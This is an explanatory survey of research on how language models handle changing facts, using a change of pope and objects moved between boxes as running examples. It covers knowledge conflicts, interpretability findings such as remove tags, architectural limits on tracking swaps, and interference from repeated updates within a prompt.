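# Do language models know who holds a role now? How they track changing facts and choose between old and new information

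## What it takes to answer a question about the present

People now use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to look things up. Much of what they look up changes, as when a pope dies, a footballer changes clubs or a courier moves a parcel between depots. An *entity state* is what is true of a person, object or office at a given moment. An *update* is a later event or statement that replaces an earlier value of the same attribute. Someone who asks a question in the present tense normally wants the *current value*, the one that holds now.

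Suppose a company collects the training text for its model while Francis is pope. In July 2025 a user asks the model "Who is the pope?", and a search tool places two articles above the question in the prompt, one from 2024 that names Francis and one from June 2025 that names Leo XIV. The right answer is Leo XIV. Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Robert Prevost on 8 May, according to Catholic News Service's *Chicago native Cardinal Prevost elected pope, takes name Leo XIV* (2025).

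A newspaper reader would work out the answer easily, but doing so takes several steps. The model has to notice that the two articles disagree. It has to know that the papacy changes hands, since otherwise one of the articles must be false. It has to put the two claims in chronological order. It also has to know roughly what today's date is, because an article from June 2025 is good evidence about July 2025 but poor evidence about 2045. Using all of this in the answer is a separate step. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, divide the task into detecting the conflict, recognizing that the fact can change, and acting on that recognition. The smaller of the two models they examined this way mostly failed to detect the conflict. The larger one often recognized that the fact could change but did not act on it.

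If the model replies "Francis" even though its prompt includes the June article with the update, it makes an *old-value error*. If it has no article and replies "Francis" from its training, it gives an *outdated answer*. Assistants did go on naming Francis after his death.

### Where the name comes from

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these numbers, and the intermediate values are called *activations*. The model uses the final activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, each run can draw only on the weights fixed by training and the text in the prompt, so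 the model cannot check a clock or a newsfeed.

So the model can get "Francis" from two sources. One is *parametric memory*, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. The other is the *context*, which consists of the instructions, conversation and documents in front of it. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, lets the model answer "Who is the pope?" with a name from several paragraphs above. At any position the model can use only earlier positions, so it processes whichever article comes first without access to the one below. The other main part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron, handles one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labor in which attention routes information and the perceptrons often retrieve stored facts.

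The weights can supply facts only up to roughly the *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Here the cutoff falls before April 2025, so the weights may hold something about a Cardinal Prevost but nothing about Pope Leo XIV. The best answer a model can give to a *closed-book question*, one asked without documents, is therefore "Francis" with a warning that this may be out of date. Developers can edit the weights, train them further, or fetch documents when the question is asked, which is *retrieval-augmented generation*. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, point out that none of these fully solves the problem. Retrieval in particular leaves the old fact in the weights, where it will inevitably conflict with the new document.

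### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The same survey classifies such clashes by where the two sides are found. In a *context-memory conflict*, a document contradicts the weights, as the June article does here. In an *inter-context conflict*, two pieces of context contradict each other, as our two articles do. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the contradiction is within the weights. Training text spans many years, so some of it will name Benedict XVI as pope and some will name Francis, and the conflict shows when a user rewords a question and gets a different answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that added context gives some control over a context-memory conflict, whereas an intra-memory conflict can arise without any document.

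Our example contains all three, and the 2024 article and the weights both point to Francis. A wrong answer is therefore hard to diagnose, because the model may have chosen wrongly between the two articles, or it may have relied on memory and barely used either. Several experiments address this by using invented facts, so that the weights contain no information about them.

A context-memory conflict, in which the prompt gives one name and the model's weights another, can arise because the world has changed or because the document is wrong. The kind of fact involved could help tell these cases apart. A *mutable fact* can change, as with who holds an office, while a *stable fact*, such as a birthplace, cannot. A fact that can change is mutable even if it has stayed the same so far. Wallat and colleagues rejected an existing dataset partly because it counted an athlete's team as stable whenever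 the athlete had not moved during the period it covered. A model that used the distinction would accept the June article's new pope and reject an article that gave his birthplace as Boston instead of Chicago.

There is some evidence that models register whether a fact can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested six models and found that confidence, internal representations and behavior under updates all differed between mutable and immutable facts. They concluded that mutable facts are easier to update. Another study, DynamicQA, reached the opposite conclusion. To find out why, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, ran each study's experiments on the other's data. They found that the studies had used different measures. MuLan counted how often a new context changed the answer, while DynamicQA measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities.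 The choice of dataset and model size also affected the results. We therefore can't assume that a model gives up "Francis" as pope more readily than it gives up a birthplace.

### Three meanings of "recent"

"Use the most recent source" sounds like a rule that settles the matter. But a statement can be recent because it stands later in the prompt, because someone published it later, or because the state of affairs it describes began later. If the search tool puts the June 2025 article last, all of these favor Leo XIV. They come apart easily, though. Suppose the user asks in December 2025 and the tool returns these documents:

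| Place in prompt | Document | Published | Pope named | In office from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | News article | June 2025 | Leo XIV | May 2025 |
| Middle | Anthology with a reprinted 2019 profile | October 2025 | Francis | March 2013 |
| Bottom | Travel guide | 2010 | Benedict XVI | April 2005 |

Going by position gives Benedict XVI, going by publication date gives Francis, and only the date from which the claim holds gives Leo XIV.

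Position is a reasonable cue in a conversation, because people correct themselves after making a mistake. In a set of retrieved documents, it doesn't show which document is newer unless someone has sorted them by date, but models respond to it anyway. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, estimated how much each document contributed to a model's summary and found that models consistently favored the earlier ones. The effect was largest in a task with documents about different things that share a name, where the first document accounted for 69 percent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's output. That task has no old and new values, so it shows an effect of position but doesn't test how models handle dates. If documents were sorted oldest first, the same bias would favor Francis, the older answer.

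Database designers have long distinguished the remaining two senses, the time at which someone recorded a fact and the time during which it holds. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a retrieval method, applies this distinction to language models and calls the two insertion time and event time. It ranks documents by event time when possible and by insertion time otherwise. A document's distance is zero if its claim holds on the date in question; otherwise the distance grows with the gap between that date and the nearer end of the period when the claim holds. If the question is who was pope on 1 July 2025, a document naming Leo XIV scores zero and one naming Francis scores 71 days. For 1 April 2025, the Francis document scores zero and the Leo XIV document 37 days. On 1 May 2025 the papacy was vacant, so the right answer is "nobody", yet the Leo XIV document is nearest because he was elected seven days later.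 Since distance alone can favour a future document, the method excludes such documents from questions about the past.

Software adds another date, the day on which a tool fetched the document. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, call this the collection date and illustrate it with the hockey player Jordan Harris. A Wikipedia revision from August 2024 has him at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 has him at the Boston Bruins. Fetching the older revision today doesn't make it current. The researchers gave models an older and a newer revision of each page, both correctly dated, and changed only the collection dates, so that one revision had the question's date and the other had the following day's. When the older revision had the question's date, five open-weight models gave the outdated answer more often, and their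 correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. On a smaller set of 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points.

Even a perfect ordering of the documents doesn't establish the current date. The user must be asking after the June article was written, but could be asking many years later. If the same model received the same prompt in 2045, the order of the articles would be unchanged, but Leo XIV might well be the wrong answer. How long an update stays correct depends on the kind of fact. An update about who is pope can stay correct for years, while one about where a parcel is may stay correct for only an hour. The model therefore needs a *date cue*, an explicit statement of time such as "today is 1 July 2025". Without one, it must rely on whatever year its training makes likely.

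### When the older source is right

A newer date doesn't make a document more credible when it contradicts a stable fact. For example, a 2026 article that gives Leo XIV a different birthplace is more likely to contain a mistake than new information.

Rumors are harder because the distinction between mutable and stable facts doesn't help with them. Suppose a blog post from late July 2025 reports that Leo XIV has resigned. It is newer than the June article, and popes can resign. Wallat and colleagues make the same point about a false report of a player's transfer. Players do change teams, so a model has to use other cues to reject the report. For a papal resignation, there would be many such cues that don't involve dates, such as whether any other outlet carries the story.

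Questions about the past can require older sources. The answer to "Who was pope in March 2025?" is Francis, and the 2024 article is the more useful of the two. Relying on newer sources for such questions can have serious consequences in court, as *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) explains. Whether a physician was negligent depends on medical knowledge at the time of the act, and a system that consults only the newest sources would judge the physician by knowledge that nobody had then.

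The best source for a question about a past date can be one published after that date. Suppose an online encyclopedia lists Leo XIV as the 266th pope on 9 May 2025, and on 12 May an editor changes the figure to 267th, the number Catholic News Service gives. The edit corrects an error and doesn't reflect any change on 12 May, so the revised version is the better source even for a question about 9 May. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for selecting revisions can discard such later corrections, and that they don't know how many of the edits in their data record events and how many correct errors.

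### Looking inside the model

When the model answers "Francis", the answer alone does not reveal which step went wrong. Researchers therefore examine the activations, mostly with two tools.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. In our example, a researcher runs the model on many prompts with different officeholders, saves the activations at a chosen layer and position, and trains the classifier to predict the current holder from a weighted sum of them. If it does well on new prompts, the information is present in an easily readable form. Barez and colleagues stress that little else follows. The model may never use the information, which can be a leftover from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the target. For example, if every training prompt puts the newest article last, a probe for "current pope" could be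 detecting the last name mentioned. A common check is to train a second probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies, though this catches a probe that is too flexible rather than a badly designed set of prompts. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's activations. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, they run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, save the activation at the word "Tower" in one layer, and copy it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model then predicts Paris instead of Rome. For the pope example, one would write two prompts that differ only in the name in the June article, copy activations from one run into the other at one layer and position at a time, and see which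 copies change the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. The results can differ: if the model needs both the name and the order of the dates, restoring only one may not help, while damaging either ruins the answer. Models also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so an important component can look like a minor one.

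Patching also finds only what differs between the chosen prompts. If two prompts differ in the name in the June article, a researcher can use them to locate where the model carries that name, but not to learn how it determines that June 2025 comes after 2024, because the dates are the same in both. To study how the model compares dates, the researcher has to keep the names fixed and swap the dates.

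## Objects moved between boxes

One of the most widely used experiments with invented facts puts everyday objects into numbered boxes. A short text lists what each box holds, then describes a series of operations that each put a new object in a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", for the model to complete. Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, with seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and twelve operations per text.

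A version with three boxes is short enough to work by hand:

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | key | lamp | hat, pen |
| Put the coin into Box 1 | key | lamp, coin | hat, pen |
| Move the hat from Box 2 to Box 1 | key | lamp, coin, hat | pen |
| Remove the lamp from Box 1 | key | coin, hat | pen |

Box 1 ends up with the coin and the hat. A model that still lists the lamp makes an old-value error.

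One can also get this answer without a table, by finding the last sentence that names each object. The last sentences that name the coin and the hat place them in Box 1, and the last one that names the lamp takes it out. The key and the pen are last named in the starting description, which puts them in other boxes. This method doesn't require knowing what the boxes held halfway through.

Kim and Schuster built the task because they distrusted earlier evidence. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas had trained a probe on the activations of models that read about beakers of colored liquid, and the probe gave the right state for about 75 percent of the beakers. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6 percent of the cases were trivial, because the beaker had never changed or had ended up empty. The probe was right in 3.1 percent of the rest. They therefore reported accuracy on their own task separately by the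 number of operations that had affected each box.

In the first comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven operations on a box, the GPT-3.5 model still listed its exact contents in more than 25 percent of cases. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting description, so they did well on boxes whose contents had not changed and very badly on the others.

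GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of program code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained its success, since a programmer's variables change value much as boxes change contents. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the idea by comparing pairs of models that differed in whether they had received extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the DeepSeek model and the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but helped smaller Llama and Gemma models only slightly. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. The best model was right on 64.9 percent of the boxes that had changed. An average over all boxes can be misleading, since the original Llama 7B scored 97.9 percent on unchanged boxes and 4.3 percent on changed ones.

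### How far newer models get

Later open models do better, but their accuracy still falls as the number of operations grows. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B two worked examples and then a slightly reworded version of the task. The model listed a box's contents correctly in 91.3 percent of cases after one operation on that box and in 57.3 percent after seven.

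Swaps are harder than puts and removals, because "Ann swaps hands with Ben" leaves out what either is holding. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models a scene with three people, one holding an apple, one a banana and one nothing. After up to ten swaps, they asked what one person held. In one condition, they told the model to write out its reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*). The table gives accuracy in percent over 50 sequences; guessing would score about 33.

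| Model | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 84 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Llama 3 70B went from answering reliably to guessing within three swaps, and asking it to write out its reasoning restored much of the lost accuracy. The same instruction did little for GPT-3.5, which made mistakes in the reasoning. GPT-4o seems not to need the instruction. Rezaee and colleagues found that its answers grew longer with the number of swaps whether or not they asked for reasoning (the correlation was 0.91 with the instruction and 0.85 without). It was apparently working through the steps without being asked, so its score doesn't measure what a model can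 do without writing them out. All of these models are now old.

The same researchers also tried a task with light switches, where each switch turns particular lights on or off. Only the last press affecting a light determines whether it is on. Without writing out its reasoning, Llama 3 70B was right in 90 percent of cases after two presses and 68 percent after ten. Relative to the 50 percent expected from guessing, this is a gentler decline than with swaps.

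In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room and asked 48 people where an object had ended up. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. They named the right place 75.3 percent of the time overall. Their accuracy fell from 87.2 percent for a single object in a single place to 65.0 percent for three objects moved among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100 percent throughout.

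More surprisingly, Drożdż and Heilbron report that a tiny model, Pythia with 410 million parameters, matched people. They measured this by giving it two continuations of each story, one with the object in the wrong place, and checking which it rated as more probable. People chose between two options and were right 79.3 percent of the time. The test may be easier than it looks, because in several of the printed example stories the wrong continuation names a container that the story has not mentioned, so a model could pick the right one by preferring words it has already seen. The examples also never require a reader to combine sentences, since the last sentence that moves an object gives its final place.

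The comparison with people also depends on the time limit. Kim and Schuster had argued that because a model can look back at every word of its prompt, a fair comparison would let people reread the text. They reported having no trouble with the boxes themselves under those conditions. The human scores in the story experiment measure what people retain from a quick reading, which is a different ability.

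### No running state

A model could answer questions about boxes by keeping a running table like the one above and updating it after each sentence, or by collecting the relevant information only after the question is asked. Tang and colleagues used linear probes to test which method CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B use.

The probes read the activations at the last word of the prompt, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". If the model had kept a running table of where every object was, those locations should be readable there. One set of probes tried to predict each object's location. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 12 percent. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the prompt, and was right nearly 90 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. So at that word,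 the model had information about the contents of Box 1 but little usable information about the other boxes.

The researchers tested whether the model stores an updated record of a box at each operation on it and fetches that record later. They placed probes on the box number in each operation. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes detected 29 percent of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13 percent of their detections were correct. At the last word of the prompt, the figures were 63 and 57 percent.

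Tang and colleagues found no evidence that the model replays the operations layer by layer once it reaches the question, working out the first state in an early layer and the next in a later one. If it did, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers than the final state. Probes for earlier states instead did best in about the same layers as probes for the final state and were less accurate, as one would expect if the model processes all the operations at once.

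Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models specifically on sequences of permutations and found signs that the models learned to merge neighboring updates into larger ones, layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has no need to do this in the boxes task, because every operation names its object and the model can just look up that object.

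The linear probes may have missed a running table of the boxes' contents stored in another form. The question also always comes last in this task. A model that saw "What will be in Box 1?" before the operations could in principle track that one box's contents as it read.

### How the model handles put, move and remove

If there is no running table, the model has to get the right answer out of separate sentences. For "put", Tang and colleagues traced the route with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the influence of individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Four groups of heads pass information along. Suppose the prompt includes "Put the coin into Box 1" and ends with "Box 1 contains the":

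1. In early layers, at the "1" in the put sentence, heads pick up the position of the coin in the sequence of objects.
2. In middle layers, at the "1" in the question, heads look back to the earlier "1" and copy that position.
3. Also in middle layers, at the final "the", heads take the position from the "1" in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the final "the" use the position to find the word "coin" and raise its probability.

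So the model passes along the answer's position in the text and retrieves the word only at the end. Prakash and colleagues described this mechanism in 2024 for texts where nothing changes. For "put", CodeLlama-13B uses many of the same heads in the last two steps and mostly different ones in the first two, though those in the first step do an equivalent job. It also encodes the position in the same way. The model treats "Put the coin into Box 1" much like a line of the starting description, since it is in effect one more statement that the coin is in Box 1.

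"Remove" can't work like this, because the model has to avoid naming the removed object. Adding a removal sentence to the prompt raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score least, so that object dropped in the ranking of possible answers. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the question was about a different box.

They then looked for a marker of removal, which they call a *remove tag*. Probes could detect that an object had been removed both at the object's name and at the box number in the removal sentence. The researchers erased this information from one place at a time to see which copy the model uses. Erasing it at the object's name brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore relied on a tag marking the object as gone, and did not use the information it had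 linking the removal to a particular box.

Global suppression is good enough for the original task because each object there exists only once, so a lamp removed from Box 1 is not in any other box.

The model handles "move" as a combination of the two. "Move the hat from Box 2 to Box 1" puts a remove tag on the hat and an *exist tag* for it at the number of its new box. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because a remove tag that applied to every box would suppress the hat in Box 1 too. Presumably the exist tag outweighs the remove tag. Tang and colleagues also saw signs of a weaker removal mechanism that does depend on the box, but they couldn't trace how the removal signal reaches the model's answer.

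Most of this detail comes from CodeLlama-13B, which does the task poorly. With no worked examples and a single put operation, it gave the complete contents in only about 19 percent of cases. Otherwise, it usually listed only the original objects or only the added ones. It named a correct object first in 91 percent of cases, and the researchers analyzed only those. The probing and tag-erasing results also held for Llama-3.1-70B, and the four groups of heads had counterparts in the small Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.1-70B needs worked examples in the prompt to be accurate, but these may change the mechanism.

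### What the remove tag gets wrong

If removal really is global, a model should fail on texts where an object is gone from one box but present in another. The original task contains no such texts, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations:

- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3. The text has "Remove the hat from Box 0" and asks about Box 3.
- **Two of a kind.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
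- **Put back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The object belongs in the answer in every case. The table shows how often the models left it out, and how many of these failures disappeared when the researchers erased the tag at the object's name, at whichever layer worked best.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired |
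|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

An instruction to remove a hat from a box that never held it could be a mistake, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the hat is gone. The two pills are the clearest test because nothing about them is ambiguous, and the larger model still left out the second pill in 27 percent of prompts. Erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of these errors, which is good evidence that the tag caused them.

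When an object is put back, the model also has to register that this happened after the removal. Erasing the tag doesn't supply that order, which is Tang and colleagues' explanation for the low repair rate in CodeLlama-13B. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these prompts, so its 50 percent repair rate covers only a handful of cases. A tag that ignored both place and order should have caused many more failures, so the larger model must have some way, besides the tag, of letting a later sentence override an earlier removal.

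Erasing the tag is not a practical remedy either. In an ordinary text, it makes the model treat the removed lamp as still in the box, so anyone using this remedy would have to know in advance which removals the model was about to misapply.

### Why a fixed number of layers matters

Some kinds of updating are harder than others for any transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each update acts as a rule that turns one state into the next, and applying all the rules in order gives the final state. The difficulty depends on whether there is a shortcut to the final state that avoids applying the rules one by one.

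When each new fact overwrites the old one, there is a shortcut to the current state. If a log records that a parcel is in Leeds, then in York, then in Hull, only the last entry matters. A light switch that flips between on and off also has a shortcut, because it is enough to check whether the number of presses is odd. Swaps are harder to track. If a ball is under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up under cup 3. If they make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up under cup 2. So neither the last swap nor the number of swaps is enough to locate the ball.

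A person would follow the ball from swap to swap, but a transformer that did this would eventually run out of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that information moves upward through a transformer's layers, so each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the state it depends on. A model could use fewer layers by merging neighboring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, much like the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained. Eight swaps would then take three rounds of merging, and 1,024 would take ten. But a model has a fixed number of layers, and the number of rounds still grows with the length of the text.

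With five or more objects, there is probably no method that needs the same number of rounds however long the text is. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain why in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. A single run of a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve. Following arbitrary swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuits to grow deeper as the input gets longer. If a transformer could follow such swaps at every length, the two classes would be the same, which almost no complexity theorist believes. The paper also shows that several state-space models, which were designed as alternatives to the transformer, have the same limit.

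Writing out the steps helps because the model runs through all its layers again for each new word. Once it has written "the ball is now under cup 3", the next run can start from there and ignore the earlier swaps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on such problems, with 8 to 128 updates. Models that wrote down the running result after every update solved all lengths, but they did no better than guessing when the researchers erased what they had written. Writing fewer steps than there were updates was not enough to solve the problem. Models that answered directly solved only short sequences, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

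The theory doesn't explain why Llama 3 70B failed after two or three swaps, since the model has dozens of layers and swaps among three people aren't in the hard class. The theory rules out success on arbitrarily long sequences. Real models tend to fail on much shorter ones because training never gave them a method that the architecture would allow.

The newest measurements agree with these findings. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by difficulty and tests Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on up to 64,000 tokens. All four did well when values stayed fixed or when each update stated the new value outright. They fell to chance on long sequences of swaps and on long sequences of increments such as "add 5 to x", even though a transformer could in theory use a shortcut to track increments, as it could for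 presses of a light switch.

### Does this count as tracking?

In its basic form, the task can be solved without working through the operations in order. Every operation names its object and states where it goes, so the last sentence about each object gives its final location, and a model can look up those sentences in parallel. Tang and colleagues describe the task as fundamentally sequential and their models' method as non-sequential, but the method is sound for this form of the task. CodeLlama-13B carries it out badly by attaching the removal to the object alone.

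Kim and Schuster also tested a version with operations that don't mention objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 4". The lookup fails here because what moves depends on what Box 2 holds at that point. Three such moves can swap the contents of two boxes by using an empty third box, so the limit described by Merrill and colleagues applies to long texts of this kind. GPT-3.5's performance fell quickly toward the random baseline as these operations accumulated.

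It seems more useful to judge tracking by which changes a model can follow than by whether it maintains a picture of the situation while reading, as people are supposed to do with a story. By the second standard, the models that Tang and colleagues examined don't track the boxes, but neither does an archivist track past mayors if she keeps no list of them in her head and finds the right one whenever someone asks. If a text reports that Prevost has succeeded Francis, the model only has to find that sentence, because it names the new holder. If the text reports only that the deputy has taken over, the model must also work out who was deputy at the time, and a model that keeps no running state has to do this when it is asked.

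## One value revised many times in a prompt

When each update states the new value outright, a model only has to find the last update. This gets harder when a prompt contains hundreds of updates to the same attribute, with all the old values still in the text. Psychologists call a similar effect in people *proactive interference*, where older items tied to a cue make a newer one harder to recall. For example, someone who has moved house may keep giving their old postcode for months.

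Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychological test of this effect for language models. They wrote a long stream of text that repeatedly gave new values to 46 categories. Part of it might read "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; landform: plain; visual art: seascape". Each category had between 3 and 400 updates, shuffled so that no category came up twice in a row. The prompt named the categories before the stream and asked for the current value of each afterwards.

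Each time the number of updates doubled, a model's accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, and all but one had fallen to zero by 400 updates. The largest models declined more slowly. People also become less accurate as old items accumulate, but their accuracy levels off in the psychological studies that Wang and Sun cite.

When the updates came in a strict sequence, unlike shuffled ones, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. For larger models in the same family, the drop came after more updates.

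With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the last update. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt, though many errors still came from the first few updates.

### Old values or sheer length

Four hundred updates to each of 46 categories make 18,400 entries, so the models might have failed because the prompt was long. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the whole stream and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two categories, and less than 5 percent of the time when it had to report all 46. Neither the prompt length nor the number of old values per category changed, so neither can explain the difference. The test instead measures how much accuracy drops when a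 model has to give many answers at once.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of updates more directly. Its prompts assign a number to a variable, overwrite it several times among unrelated lines, and ask for the current value. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent, with 100 prompts per cell.

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
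|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 85 | 70 |
| 8 | 51 | 45 | 38 |

At the same lengths, the model was nearly perfect when nothing was overwritten. Extra lines therefore lowered accuracy mainly when there were old values to confuse with the current one. Larger models tolerated more updates. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 prompts, each time giving an old value.

*DSV-Mem* (2026), a benchmark built around professional workflows, reports a similar result for much longer inputs. Accuracy stayed between 45.3 and 48.3 percent with up to 96,000 tokens of added irrelevant material, but generally fell as the number of relevant updates rose.

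Of the 333 errors that Qwen2.5-7B made in the overwriting task, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values of other variables in the prompt. This pattern depends on the task. When Guo and colleagues scored the boxes task by the same strict rule, only 25.9 percent of errors exactly matched an earlier state of the box.

Quantization, which many companies use to save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, can make the problem worse. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, compared the usual 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit version. After 64 updates to a word such as someone's mood or favorite color, the 16-bit version was 81.0 percent accurate and the 4-bit version was 68.3 percent accurate. Averaged over the whole experiment, the gap between the two versions was only 1.1 points, so an ordinary benchmark could easily miss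 it. The two other models they tested also lost accuracy on words after many updates, but numerical values showed no such loss.

### Telling the model to forget

Telling the model which values no longer count helped only a little. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, which improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. The remaining errors clustered around values just before the instruction, so the instruction seems to have made the model more likely to answer with those values. Wang and Sun also asked models to work out where the answer would be before giving it. The models correctly said it would be at the end, but were no more accurate.

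A fake break in the conversation worked much better. The researchers inserted a question about the values so far, an invented reply, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per category as it had at 30 to 45 without it. But the break weakens the influence of everything before it, which would include any value set once at the start and never changed.

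### Better at the first value than the last

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models streams of the same kind and asked for either the first or the last value in each category. Asking for the first value measures how much later items disturb an earlier one, which psychologists call *retroactive interference*. Average accuracy on first values was still 96 percent with 50 values per category but fell to 25 percent with 300. On last values, it fell from 94 percent with three values per category to 3 percent with 300.

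Every model did better on first values than on last values over the whole range. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new learning disturbs old memories more than the reverse. The gap between first and last values varied widely across models. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on first values but ranked 35th on last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost equally well on both.

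Reading in one direction may explain part of this, since the first entries can influence how a model processes everything after them. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested this on a small scale by training different networks to recall lists. A network that read strictly from left to right favored the beginning of the list. T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere. The lists had no overwritten values, so the result concerns position in general.

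More than 97 percent of the wrong answers in the 39-model study gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user who received an old value would typically have had no warning. The exceptions were explicit refusals, which occurred in 8.6 percent of the cases where a model failed to produce any value for the latest update.

The scores of individual models call for some caution. Chattaraj and Raj combine accuracy at all six loads into one number, with a maximum of about 188. GPT-5 and o1 both score 186.4 for first values, although at a load of 300 GPT-5's accuracy was 38 percent and o1's was 100 percent. These figures can't all be right. The study also found that model size was a weak predictor of accuracy on last values, contrary to Wang and Sun. But many of its sizes are estimates, because the developers haven't published them, while Wang and Sun compared only open models.

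The studies also differ on which old value models give when they answer wrongly. In the 39-model study, wrong answers at the lowest load came mostly from early in the stream. In the overwriting task, Qwen2.5-7B tended to give the most recent old value. It did so in all 54 errors with two old values, 92 of 113 with four, and 72 of 164 with eight. Having to report 46 categories at once may change how a model searches, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

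### Mentioning an old value again

People often mention an old value after replacing it. To study this, Guo and colleagues built 1,200 dialogues in which a user revises preferences about meals, music and learning. In one, the user says visual materials work best, later switches to reading, and then changes a music preference. Near the end, the user brings up visual materials again, and the model must give the user's current learning style.

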